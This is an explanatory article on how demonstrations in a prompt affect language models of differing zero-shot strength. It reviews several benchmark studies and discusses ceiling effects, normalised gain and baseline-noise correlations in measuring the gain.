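# Why examples in the prompt help weaker language models more than stronger ones

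## What are demonstrations, and how is their benefit measured?

Language models that do badly on a task often do much better when the prompt includes a few solved examples. Models that already do well tend to gain little from the same examples, and some lose accuracy.

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers it uses to compute each prediction. A user gives the model a text, called the prompt, and reads the continuation as the answer.

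A demonstration is a solved example, an input with its answer, placed in the prompt before the real question. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations and only states the task and asks the question. A k-shot prompt has k demonstrations, and "few-shot" covers any small k. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) set out these terms in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, when they tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Their few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit. Most recent studies use sixteen or fewer.

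In-context learning is the change in a model's behaviour caused by demonstrations in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model to a task, changes the weights and typically needs thousands of labelled examples or more. Despite the word "learning", Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it saw in training. They also found that larger versions of GPT-3 often gained more from demonstrations than smaller ones, the reverse of the recent pattern.

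### One question, two prompts

Sorting news articles by topic is a common test. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models place articles in one of four categories, and the prompts below follow the pattern of theirs. The zero-shot version consists of an instruction and the article in question, with a blank for the category:

```
Sort the news article into one of four categories: World, Sports,
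Business, Science/Technology. Reply with the category name alone.

Article: Shares in a maker of electric aircraft fell after a failed
test flight.
Category:
```

The two-shot version keeps the instruction and puts two solved articles before the question:

```
Sort the news article into one of four categories: World, Sports,
Business, Science/Technology. Reply with the category name alone.

Article: A chipmaker doubled its quarterly profit on demand for its
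new processor.
Category: Business

Article: The striker will miss the tournament after knee surgery.
Category: Sports

Article: Shares in a maker of electric aircraft fell after a failed
test flight.
Category:
```

The correct answer is Business. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) separates four kinds of information that such examples can supply, and all four are present here. The examples contain label names (Business, Sports). They show the answer format, a single capitalized category name with no explanation. They give evidence about the rule that connects articles to labels. The chipmaker's profits could have gone under Science/Technology, so the example that puts them under Business also settles the doubtful case of the aircraft maker. The examples also show the subject matter and style of the texts, which are one-sentence news reports in English.

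Much of this repeats the instruction. A model that follows instructions reliably already has the label names and the format from the instruction, and if it also classifies company news as Business without help, the examples add nothing. Without the instruction, the same two examples are the model's only information about the task, and they omit the labels World and Science/Technology. Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, tested models with no instruction, so their zero-shot prompt contained little more than the sentence to classify. Zero-shot scores reported in two studies can therefore come from very different prompts.

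### Base models, instruction tuning and reasoning

How well a model does with only an instruction depends on its training. A base model is trained to predict text, with little or no training in answering requests. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is plausible text. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow a task stated in plain words. After it, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

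Demonstrations suit base models well, since the natural continuation of a text that alternates questions and answers is another answer. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team used demonstrations in most of its tests of the base versions, with eight for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and five for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. From the same base models, the team trained an Instruct version, which answers briefly, and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning first. Because a later stage of base training included instruction data and reasoning traces, even an Olmo base model has seen some requests with their responses.

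Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model, which means its developers trained it to produce long reasoning without being asked. This training usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training reinforces those that earn a reward, for instance for a correct final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such recipe: training on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then ordinary training on a mixture of reasoning and other data, then reinforcement learning again.

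A chain of thought is the series of written steps that comes before an answer. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can get a model with no special reasoning training to write one, and so can a worked solution, which is a demonstration that shows the reasoning as well as the answer. If the question is what twelve pens cost at three for £2, an answer-only demonstration gives "£8", while a worked solution says that twelve pens make four sets of three and that four sets cost 4 × £2 = £8. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) told the models to reason step by step in every prompt, with and without worked solutions, so any difference they measured came from the solutions and not from the request to reason.

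### The gain and its units

The benefit of demonstrations, called the gain, is few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy on the same questions. A negative gain means the examples lowered accuracy.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 204 Ukrainian news texts in seven categories. Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, scored 35.8% without demonstrations and 73.0% with them. In whole questions that is 73 right answers out of 204 and then 149, an increase of 76, and 76 out of 204 is 37.3%. The gain is 37.3 percentage points. (Subtracting the rounded scores gives 37.2.)

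Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, while per cent measures change relative to a starting value. The model's rise from 73 right answers to 149 is a 104 per cent increase, but its fall from 131 mistakes to 55 is a 58 per cent decrease. The choice between points and per cent matters most for models that start near the bottom. Mistral 7B, in the same test, rose from 6.9% to 54.4%, which is 47.5 points or nearly 700 per cent. Relative figures would inflate the gains of the weakest models simply because they start low, so gains below are in percentage points. Points are also biased, because a model that starts at 95% cannot gain more than five.

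Small changes in accuracy can be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model and the largest of the twelve, fell from 58.3% to 55.9% on the news texts with examples in the prompt. That drop of five questions out of 204 was too small for Ovcharov's significance test to distinguish from chance. Taken alone, it is better evidence that the examples didn't help than that they did harm.

Some studies report macro F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a category combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of that category's articles that the model labels correctly. Macro F1 averages these scores across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Dwivedi and Soni use it because their sample had more sports articles than world news articles. Differences in macro F1 can be interpreted much like differences in accuracy, though the two measures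 are not interchangeable.

### Which model is the stronger one?

People call a model stronger when it has more parameters, came out later, or scores higher. These often go together, but when they don't, the choice of measure can reverse the finding. In Ovcharov's news test, Qwen3 14B scored 40.0% zero-shot and gained 35.0 points from demonstrations, while the smaller Nemotron 8B scored 51.0% and gained 26.0. The stronger model therefore gained more if strength means size, but less if it means zero-shot accuracy.

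Release date is also an unreliable guide to a model's strength. Llama 4 Scout came out after Llama 3.3 70B but scored lower in Dwivedi and Soni's zero-shot test, with an F1 of 0.877 against 0.907. Age and size can also suggest opposite rankings. Cheng and colleagues count Qwen2.5 1.5B, a recent model, among the relatively strong ones at mathematics, and they found that worked solutions did not help it. Worked solutions significantly improved the results of Llama 2 7B, which is older and has more than four times as many parameters.

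A model's rank can also change from one task to the next. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, a general collection of such sentence pairs, Phi-4-mini reached 80.7% with its best prompt and Llama 3.1 8B reached 68.9%, though the Llama model has about twice as many parameters. On SciTail, which draws on school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 87.1% and Phi-4-mini 74.6%.

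For these reasons, "stronger" and "weaker" refer here to a model's zero-shot accuracy on the task in question, so a small model can be stronger than a larger one. Nearly all the models in these comparisons are open-weight ones with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and even the stronger ones are usually far behind the best systems of late 2026.

This definition has two problems. The first is that zero-shot accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model, and rewording the prompt can change it a lot. Marinescu and colleagues kept a sentiment task the same and changed only the class names, from sensible ones such as "fear", "angry" and "happy" to near-random words such as "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy". Across those sets of names and three sizes of Llama model, zero-shot accuracy on the three-class task ranged from 33%, the level expected from guessing, to 87%. The second problem is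 that zero-shot accuracy is used both to rank the models and to calculate the gain, so an unlucky zero-shot run makes a model look weaker and its gain look larger.

### How researchers pick the demonstrations

The simplest method is to put the same demonstrations before every question. Dwivedi and Soni drew theirs once from a separate pool of articles, balanced the categories as far as the number of examples allowed, and kept the examples in category order. A fixed set makes a test easy to repeat, but the result depends on a few particular examples, and a two-shot prompt for a four-category task always leaves two categories without an example.

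With random selection, researchers draw the demonstrations from a pool of solved examples, preferably several times. Dikaios and colleagues drew ten sets of fifteen, removed all 150 examples from the test questions so that no test question also appeared as a demonstration, and averaged the results over the ten sets.

Retrieval picks different demonstrations for each question, usually those most similar to it. A program compares the question with every example in the pool, either by the words they share or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. For the article about the aircraft maker, it might return other reports of falling shares or failed tests. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed this work in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* and reported that retrieved demonstrations consistently beat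 fixed and random ones. Most of the studies they covered used GPT-3 or models of its generation. Later results are less favourable. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that take images as well as text, similar demonstrations had no consistent advantage over random ones.

However the gain from demonstrations is measured, it depends on which examples are drawn and in what order. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, tested this with eight models of up to 13 billion parameters on eight language tasks. For each model and task, they drew twenty examples, shuffled them into twenty different orders, and measured accuracy as they added the examples one at a time. They then repeated this with four new draws. With one demonstration, a model's accuracy could be well above or well below its zero-shot accuracy, depending on the example. On average,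 accuracy rose over about the first eight examples and then levelled off, but in individual orderings it kept fluctuating up to twenty. A reliable estimate of the gain therefore averages over several draws and reports the spread, as in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which gives a standard deviation over the sampled demonstrations for its sixteen-shot scores. When a study uses one fixed set, a gain or loss of a few points may be due to the examples as much as to the model.

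## Do weaker models gain more from demonstrations?

When researchers test several models on the same questions with and without demonstrations, the models that score lowest without them usually gain the most, and strong models often have the largest losses. However, the size of this pattern varies greatly between tasks, some studies find no trend, and one study's results table contradicts its claim to have found one.

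### Ten open-weight models on the same questions

The widest comparison is Ovcharov's test on Ukrainian news topics, in which ten of the twelve models gave usable answers. Their zero-shot accuracy ranged from 6.9% to 58.3%. The five models that started lowest gained 32.7 points on average from demonstrations, and the five that started highest gained 15.1. Individual models varied widely around that trend. Gemma 3 12B started at 56.9% and gained 2.5 points, while Qwen3 32B started at 57.8% and gained 14.7.

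The three Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because they come from one developer and differ mainly in size. The 8B model gained 37.3 points, the 14B model 35.0 and the 32B model 14.7. Zero-shot accuracy rose with size, from 35.8% to 40.0% to 57.8%. With demonstrations, all three models reached about the same accuracy (73.0%, 75.0% and 72.5%), so those with the lowest zero-shot accuracy gained the most.

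Six of the other seven models also converged, at a lower level. Without demonstrations, their scores spanned 51 points, from Mistral 7B (lowest) to Llama 3.3 70B (highest). With demonstrations, all six scored between 54.4% and 59.3%.

Gains were much smaller on Ovcharov's second task, averaging 3.4 points against 23.9 on the news texts. The models read the facts of a Ukrainian court case and chose one of seven outcomes. The 196 cases were spread evenly over the outcomes, so guessing would score about 14%. Only Falcon3 7B and Qwen3 8B, the two weakest models on this task, improved by more than chance could explain, each by 9.7 points. As on the news texts, weaker models gained more, with the five weakest averaging 5.7 points and the five strongest 1.1. The demonstrations may have been poor, because Ovcharov cut each one to 300 characters to fit the smaller models' prompts. The full texts typically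 run to between 5,000 and 30,000 characters, so such a short excerpt can easily omit whatever decided the case.

### What the demonstrations change inside a model

Ovcharov also looked for an internal sign of how much each model used its demonstrations. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a hidden state at each token, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has worked out so far. Ovcharov measured the cosine distance between the hidden states with and without demonstrations, at the point where the model gives its answer. This distance is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

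The few-shot prompts were five to eight times longer than the zero-shot ones, and a longer prompt can shift the hidden state whatever its content. Ovcharov therefore ran each question a third time with random text of the same length in place of the demonstrations. Subtracting the random-text shift from the demonstration shift gives what Ovcharov calls the content delta, the part of the change attributed to what the examples contain. For IBM's Granite 8B, the demonstrations shifted the state by 0.610 and random text by 0.087, a content delta of 0.523. For Llama 3.3 70B, the shifts were 0.319 and 0.252, a content delta of 0.067.

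Models with a larger content delta tended to gain more. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between content delta and the news gain was 0.65, where 1 means the two measures rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The total shift, without the random-text correction, had almost no relation to the gain. In the Qwen3 family, the content delta fell as model size increased, from 0.219 to 0.168 to 0.139, which fits the idea that examples give larger models less new information. But a low content delta could also mean that a model fails to use the information in the examples, and the measure cannot distinguish these explanations. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B both had low content deltas, yet with demonstrations one scored 72.5% and the other 55.9%.

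Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.65 runs from near zero to about 0.9. Leaving out one model can also change it substantially. Ovcharov reports that the correlation weakens to 0.50 without Granite 8B, but the published figures imply that it rises to about 0.86, because Granite has the highest content delta and only a middling gain. Zero-shot accuracy alone predicts the news gain about as well, with a rank correlation of roughly −0.75, though this is partly because the gain is calculated from zero-shot accuracy. Random text also lacks grammar and ordinary word patterns as well as meaning, so the subtraction may remove more than the effect of length.

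In a separate experiment, Ovcharov tested whether the demonstrations were causing Llama 3.3 70B's small loss of accuracy on the news texts. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it processes a later one. Blocking all attention from the final token of the prompt to the demonstrations raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.3%, just above the zero-shot score of 58.3%. The gain was seven questions out of 204, which is weak evidence that the demonstrations did harm. The block was also incomplete, because the question's tokens could still attend to the demonstrations and pass information to the final token. Ovcharov ran this test on only one model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to save memory, and could not rule out that the compression caused the loss.

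### Losses among stronger models

Larger losses appear in an earlier experiment on court decisions, in which the models started from much higher accuracy. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, gave seven models the full text of 273 decisions and asked for the outcome. Zero-shot accuracy ran from 86.8% to 96.0% because the text included the ruling. Three demonstrations raised the accuracy of the weakest model, Qwen3 32B, by 2.9 points. They lowered the accuracy of the strongest, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3, by 12.8 points, and of the second strongest, Qwen3 235B, by 26.0 points, from 93.8% to 67.8%. The outcome was "granted" in 84% of the decisions, so always answering "granted" would have been more accurate than Qwen3 235B with demonstrations.

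Among the models between those extremes, the weaker ones did not consistently gain more. Amazon's Nova Pro, third strongest at 92.3%, gained 0.4 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, second weakest at 89.7%, lost 8.8. On an easier task, sorting the same decisions into civil, criminal, commercial and administrative cases, the three strongest models lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points and the weakest gained 1.5. On a third task, extracting the laws cited in each decision, demonstrations changed no model's score by more than half a point.

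Ovcharov suspected that the three examples, drawn from the rarer outcomes, had misled the models about how common each outcome was. Five examples in roughly natural proportions, four "granted" and one "denied", did no better. Qwen3 235B lost 26.4 points and Nemotron Super 3 lost 15.8. The size of the Qwen3 235B loss is less certain than its direction, because the same model with the original prompt scored 67.8% in the main results but 49.1% in a further test of different instructions. The paper does not explain the difference.

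A similar split appears in a very different task, checking reasoning about images. In *VLRMBench*, Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested models that read both images and text as reward models, which grade the output of other models. Each model received a question about an image and a written chain of reasoning, and had to mark every step as sound or faulty. One demonstration raised the F1 scores of the two weaker models, Qwen2.5-VL 3B by 1.6 points and Llama 3.2 11B by 8.3. It lowered the scores of the two stronger models, InternVL2.5 78B by 6.2 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o by 2.0. A second demonstration changed little, except that GPT-4o lost another 1.2 points. The effect did not decline steadily with model strength, since GPT-4o was the strongest of the four without demonstrations but lost less than InternVL2.5. The researchers ran the comparison on only one of the benchmark's twelve tasks.

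They suggest that the smaller models needed the example to learn that the answer had to be a string of 0s and 1s, and that the example interfered with the larger models' own understanding. The experiment tested neither part of this explanation.

### Very small models, and examples seen in training

At the other end of the scale, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters on relation extraction. In this task, the model reads a sentence with two names marked in it and states how they are related, for instance that a person was born in a place. They fine-tuned two versions of each model on labelled examples, one with plain prompts and one with two demonstrations in each prompt, and tested each version with the kind of prompt it had trained on. They scored the answers by F1, excluding the "no relation" category.

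Models with fewer than a billion parameters gained 13.2 points on average from the two-demonstration version, and the 3B models gained 0.5. Unlike the gains above, these come from having demonstrations in training as well as in the test. To separate the two roles, the researchers also tested the demonstration-trained models without demonstrations. The sub-billion models scored 37.3 without demonstrations and 77.8 with them, compared with 64.7 when they were trained and tested on plain prompts. The corresponding scores for the 3B models were 67.9, 82.3 and 81.7. Training with examples had mainly made the models dependent on examples, and the smallest models became the most dependent.

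The study does not report the opposite combination, training on plain prompts and testing with demonstrations, which would be closer to ordinary few-shot prompting. It also does not report how the models performed before fine-tuning. Its results therefore show more about how small models adapt to a prompt format than about what they can learn from a prompt alone.

The contrast between sizes also depends on excluding two failures. Without demonstrations, one version of SmolLM3 3B, a model that can reason before it answers, began writing out its reasoning where the label should have been and scored zero. One version of Qwen2.5 3B used relation names from the wrong dataset and scored 27.7. Two demonstrations fixed both problems and raised the scores by 78.4 and 54.7 points. The researchers excluded both cases because the faults were in the output format rather than in the ability to find relations.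 Including them would raise the average gain of the 3B models to 15.2 points, above that of the sub-billion models. Smaller models would then no longer show larger gains, but models with low zero-shot accuracy still would, since the two versions that scored worst without examples gained the most.

*Fùxì* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for classical Chinese, makes the strongest claim about model size, but its own figures do not support it. The paper tested models with five demonstrations on tasks such as couplet writing, in which the model supplies the second line of a pair. It reports that, on tasks like this one, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters gained 27.4 points on average and models above 20 billion gained 5.9. But 27.4 is exactly the couplet gain of a single model, InternLM2.5 7B, which rose from 32.4% to 59.8% and is not below 7 billion parameters. Three models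 in the couplet results are below that size. Qwen2 0.5B lost 24.6 points, Qwen2.5 1.5B gained 3.2, and Qwen2.5 3B lost 43.8, for an average loss of 21.7. The one model with a published size above 20 billion, Qwen2.5 72B, gained 20.4.

The couplet score is also narrow, since it checks only whether the second line has the right number of characters. Ten of the 17 models lost accuracy on it, and the changes varied too much between related models to be attributed to size. Qwen2.5 3B lost 43.8 points, while Qwen2.5 7B gained 43.0. On multiple-choice reading comprehension, the weaker models did worse with demonstrations and the stronger ones barely changed. Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 63.2% to 42.1% and Llama 3.1 8B from 49.3% to 26.5%, while Qwen2.5 72B went from 85.2% to 84.3%.

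The table shows selected models from each comparison, ordered within each task from lowest to highest zero-shot score. The figures for relation extraction and grading reasoning steps are F1 scores multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracies in per cent.

| Study and task | Model | Zero-shot | With demonstrations | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovcharov, news topics | Mistral 7B | 6.9 | 54.4 | +47.5 |
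| | Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 73.0 | +37.3 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 40.0 | 75.0 | +35.0 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 57.8 | 72.5 | +14.7 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 55.9 | −2.5 |
| Ovcharov, court outcomes from the facts | Qwen3 8B | 24.0 | 33.7 | +9.7 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 38.8 | 40.3 | +1.5 |
| Ovcharov, court outcomes from the full text | Qwen3 32B | 86.8 | 89.7 | +2.9 |
| | Qwen3 235B | 93.8 | 67.8 | −26.0 |
| | Nemotron Super 3 | 96.0 | 83.2 | −12.8 |
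| Ruan and colleagues, grading reasoning steps, one demonstration | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 29.9 | 31.5 | +1.6 |
| | Llama 3.2 11B | 33.9 | 42.2 | +8.3 |
| | InternVL2.5 78B | 62.1 | 55.9 | −6.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 73.7 | 71.7 | −2.0 |
| Christou and Tsoumakas, relation extraction after fine-tuning | Under 1B (average) | 64.7 | 77.8 | +13.2 |
| | 3B (average, two failures excluded) | 81.7 | 82.3 | +0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, couplets | Qwen2.5 7B | 28.0 | 71.0 | +43.0 |
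| | Qwen2.5 3B | 56.6 | 12.8 | −43.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 65.4 | 85.8 | +20.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, reading comprehension | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.2 | 42.1 | −21.1 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 85.2 | 84.3 | −0.9 |

### How general the pattern is

Other studies add support, but not uniformly. Dwivedi and Soni report that proprietary models benefited less than open-weight ones on English news, though this result depends on how they scored the answers. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues found that worked solutions helped an older model but not a recent one. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested three models in Russian, English and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, on a task with two possible answers. The average gain from demonstrations was close to zero. YandexGPT-5-Lite 8B, the strongest model without demonstrations,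 lost 3.0 points on average and Phi-3-mini gained 4.7, but with only 100 questions per language, either change could be due to chance.

Model size alone predicts the gain from demonstrations even less reliably. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) shows no steady trend with size across the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 models it covers. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* shows larger gains for the larger models in most families.

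Christou and Tsoumakas tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with zero-shot prompts. The two models averaged 69.3 and 66.2 on seven general collections of relations, below the best of the small fine-tuned models, so demonstrations had room to help them. None of these comparisons measured the gain from demonstrations for the strongest models of late 2026.

Reasoning models are almost as poorly covered. Ovcharov switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models in the news and court-facts tests. The one model in those tests built specifically to reason, a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, gave no valid answers on either task. The comparisons are therefore most informative about models that answer without reasoning first, on tasks where the answer is a short label.

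## How much of the difference is a ceiling effect?

Stronger models have less headroom, meaning the distance between their zero-shot accuracy and the highest attainable score, so part of the pattern is simple arithmetic. To see how large a part, it helps to follow individual questions. When demonstrations enter the prompt, some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The gain is the difference:

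```
gain = share of questions that change from wrong to right
       − share of questions that change from right to wrong
```

A model that already gets most answers right has few mistakes for examples to correct, so a ceiling effect can explain a small gain but not a loss. In Ovcharov's test on the full text of court decisions, Qwen3 235B got 256 of 273 answers right without examples and 185 with them. The examples therefore made at least 71 right answers wrong, and 88 if they also corrected all 17 of its original mistakes.

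Strong models also have more right answers to lose. Suppose that demonstrations correct 40% of every model's mistakes and spoil 5% of its right answers. A model with a zero-shot accuracy of 40% then gains 24 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 22. A model that starts at 70% gains 8.5 points, and one that starts at 95% loses almost 3. At these rates, demonstrations lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 89%. So weak models can gain a lot and strong models can lose a little even if they all respond to demonstrations in the same way. To establish that strong models make less use of examples, or that examples mislead them more easily, a study has to show that the rates differ between models.

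### Points, errors and odds

Even when examples don't hurt either model, which one they help more depends on how we measure the gain. Suppose examples raise a weak model's accuracy from 40% to 60% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%. The weak model gains four times as many percentage points, 20 against 5. But the strong model halves its errors, from 10 per hundred questions to 5, while the weak model cuts its errors by only a third, from 60 to 40. The gains are almost equal in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The weak model's odds rise by a factor of 2.25, from 40:60 to 60:40, and the strong model's by a factor of 2.11, from 90:10 to 95:5.

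Physics teachers call the share of errors removed "normalised gain". Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected test scores from before and after 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. He divided each course's average gain by the largest gain possible (100 minus the average score before the course). Raw gains correlated at −0.49 with starting scores, so classes that knew less at the start seemed to learn more. For normalised gains, the correlation was +0.02.

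Normalised gain is also biased. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) used data on 4,551 students to compare it with a measure that divides the gain by the spread of the students' scores. They concluded that normalised gain favours groups with high starting scores. It also exaggerates losses when a model starts near 100%. Nemotron Super 3, which fell from 96.0% to 83.2% on the court decisions, has a normalised gain of −3.2, because its mistakes more than quadrupled. A model that starts at 40% cannot score below −0.67, even if demonstrations make it get every question wrong.

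Psychologists call this the problem of removable interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, as when demonstrations help weak models more than strong ones. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that memory researchers want to know about stored information but measure the probability of a correct answer, and that the curve linking the two is usually unknown. In Loftus's example, people seem to forget faster in one condition than in another, but of four plausible curves, two preserve this difference, one removes it and one reverses it. Only a crossover interaction, in which the order of the conditions changes, remains under every rising curve. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, applied the point to claims about forgetting and ageing. *Modeling the link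 between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that it holds for right-or-wrong answers in general, because two effects that add up on an unbounded scale can interact once researchers express them as probabilities.

The invented pair of models has no crossover, so which one the examples helped more depends on the scale. Real results sometimes do cross over. In Ovcharov's news test, Qwen3 8B started 22.5 points below Llama 3.3 70B and finished about 17 points above it, and no change of scale can make those effects equal. The table below gives the three measures for all ten models, calculated from the published scores.

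| Model | Zero-shot (%) | With demonstrations (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed, net (%) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.9 | 54.4 | +47.5 | 51 | 16.2 |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9 | 58.3 | +29.4 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Nemo 12B | 32.4 | 58.3 | +26.0 | 38 | 2.9 |
| Granite 8B | 33.3 | 56.9 | +23.5 | 35 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 73.0 | +37.3 | 58 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0 | 75.0 | +35.0 | 58 | 4.5 |
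| Nemotron 8B | 51.0 | 77.0 | +26.0 | 53 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 | 59.3 | +2.5 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8 | 72.5 | +14.7 | 35 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 55.9 | −2.5 | −6 | 0.9 |

Across the ten models, the correlation between zero-shot accuracy and the gain from examples is −0.84 when the gain is measured in points and −0.88 when it is measured as the logarithm of the odds factor. It weakens to −0.56 when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed, and to only −0.14 without Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. The other eight models removed between 35% and 58% of their errors, and for them, room to improve explains most of the trend. It does not explain the results for Gemma and Llama, which had more than 40 points left to gain and gained almost nothing. These two models were chosen for exclusion after their results were known, so the comparison describes the data but does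 not test the explanation.

Headroom does not explain the Qwen3 results as easily, because the 32B model gained less than the smaller Qwen3 models on every scale. It might still explain them if the true ceiling is well below 100%, for instance because some articles fit two categories. If the ceiling were 77%, the best score any model reached, Qwen3 32B would have used 77% of its headroom and Qwen3 8B about 90%, so the two would look much more alike. Llama 3.3 70B would still have had almost 19 points to gain.

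### Noise in the zero-shot score

Part of a correlation such as −0.84 would appear even if the gain from examples had nothing to do with a model's strength. The gain is the score with examples minus the zero-shot score, so any error in the zero-shot score shifts the gain in the opposite direction.

Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, work out the extreme case for medical measurements, in which two scores are unrelated and have the same variance, v. The change from the first score to the second has variance 2v and covariance −v with the first score. The correlation between the starting score and the change is therefore −v/√(v × 2v), or −0.71, from noise alone. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported the largest falls in patients who started with the highest pressure, and readers concluded that the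 drugs were more potent in those patients. The association disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

When the two scores have some real relation, as one language model's two scores usually do, the noise benchmark lies between −0.71 and zero. Either way, zero is the wrong value to test against. In the early 1960s, Oldham proposed correlating the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the starting score, so that an error in one score no longer pushes the result in a fixed direction. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, show that this tests whether the spread of scores changed, since Oldham's correlation is zero exactly when the two sets of scores are equally spread out.

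In Ovcharov's news test, the standard deviation of the ten models' scores fell from 16.3 points without demonstrations to 9.1 with them. Oldham's method gives a correlation of −0.56, which matches the earlier −0.56 only by coincidence. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to +0.11, so the true correlation could be zero. The result also depends heavily on Mistral 7B, which scored 6.9% without demonstrations, below the 14% expected from guessing. Without that model, the correlation weakens to −0.30.

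Oldham's method has a weakness too. As Chiolero and colleagues explain, it estimates how the change relates to the midpoint between the two measurements, not to the starting point. They simulated body-mass measurements for 500 children, so they knew the true values, and in most scenarios the method did not recover the true correlation. Blomqvist's correction did, provided that the researchers knew how much of the variation in starting measurements was measurement error.

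One source of that error is the choice of questions. If the test had used a different 204 articles, the zero-shot scores of these ten models would typically have moved by about 3.3 points, which accounts for 4% of the variance between the models. In the uncorrected data, a model that starts ten points higher gains 7.9 points less. Blomqvist's correction changes this to 7.8, so the choice of questions explains almost none of the relationship. Measurement error would have to be about 14.5 points to explain all of it. Prompt wording can shift zero-shot accuracy by that much, as it did when Marinescu and colleagues changed the class names, but a test with one zero-shot prompt per model cannot show whether that happened here.

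So the link between a low starting score and a large gain is probably real for these ten models and these prompts, but ten models are too few to show that it holds for models in general. Later studies could easily avoid the problem by measuring zero-shot accuracy twice, for example on two halves of the test questions, and using one score to rank the models and the other to calculate the gain. Chiolero and colleagues found that a repeated measurement of this kind is biased towards showing no relationship, which is the safer error here.

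Ruling out noise does not show that a ceiling caused the shrinking spread. Stroke researchers have argued over the same ambiguity. Many patients seem to regain about 70% of the movement they could regain, so those with the worst impairment improve most. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that scores would also converge if everyone improved by the same amount and the best patients reached the top of the scale, or if the scale were uneven. Oldham's method cannot separate these explanations. Goldsmith and colleagues recommend fitting each one to some of the patients and checking which best predicts the outcomes of the rest. Doing this for language models would take many more than ten models.

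### Which questions do demonstrations rescue?

Demonstrations can correct some of a model's answers and make others wrong, and accuracy figures show only the net effect. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, examined individual questions instead. They sort a model's questions into three zones: those it solves without demonstrations, those it solves only with demonstrations, and those it fails either way. The second is the model's zone of proximal development, named after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what learners can do with help but not alone. Its size is the most that demonstrations could add to the model's accuracy.

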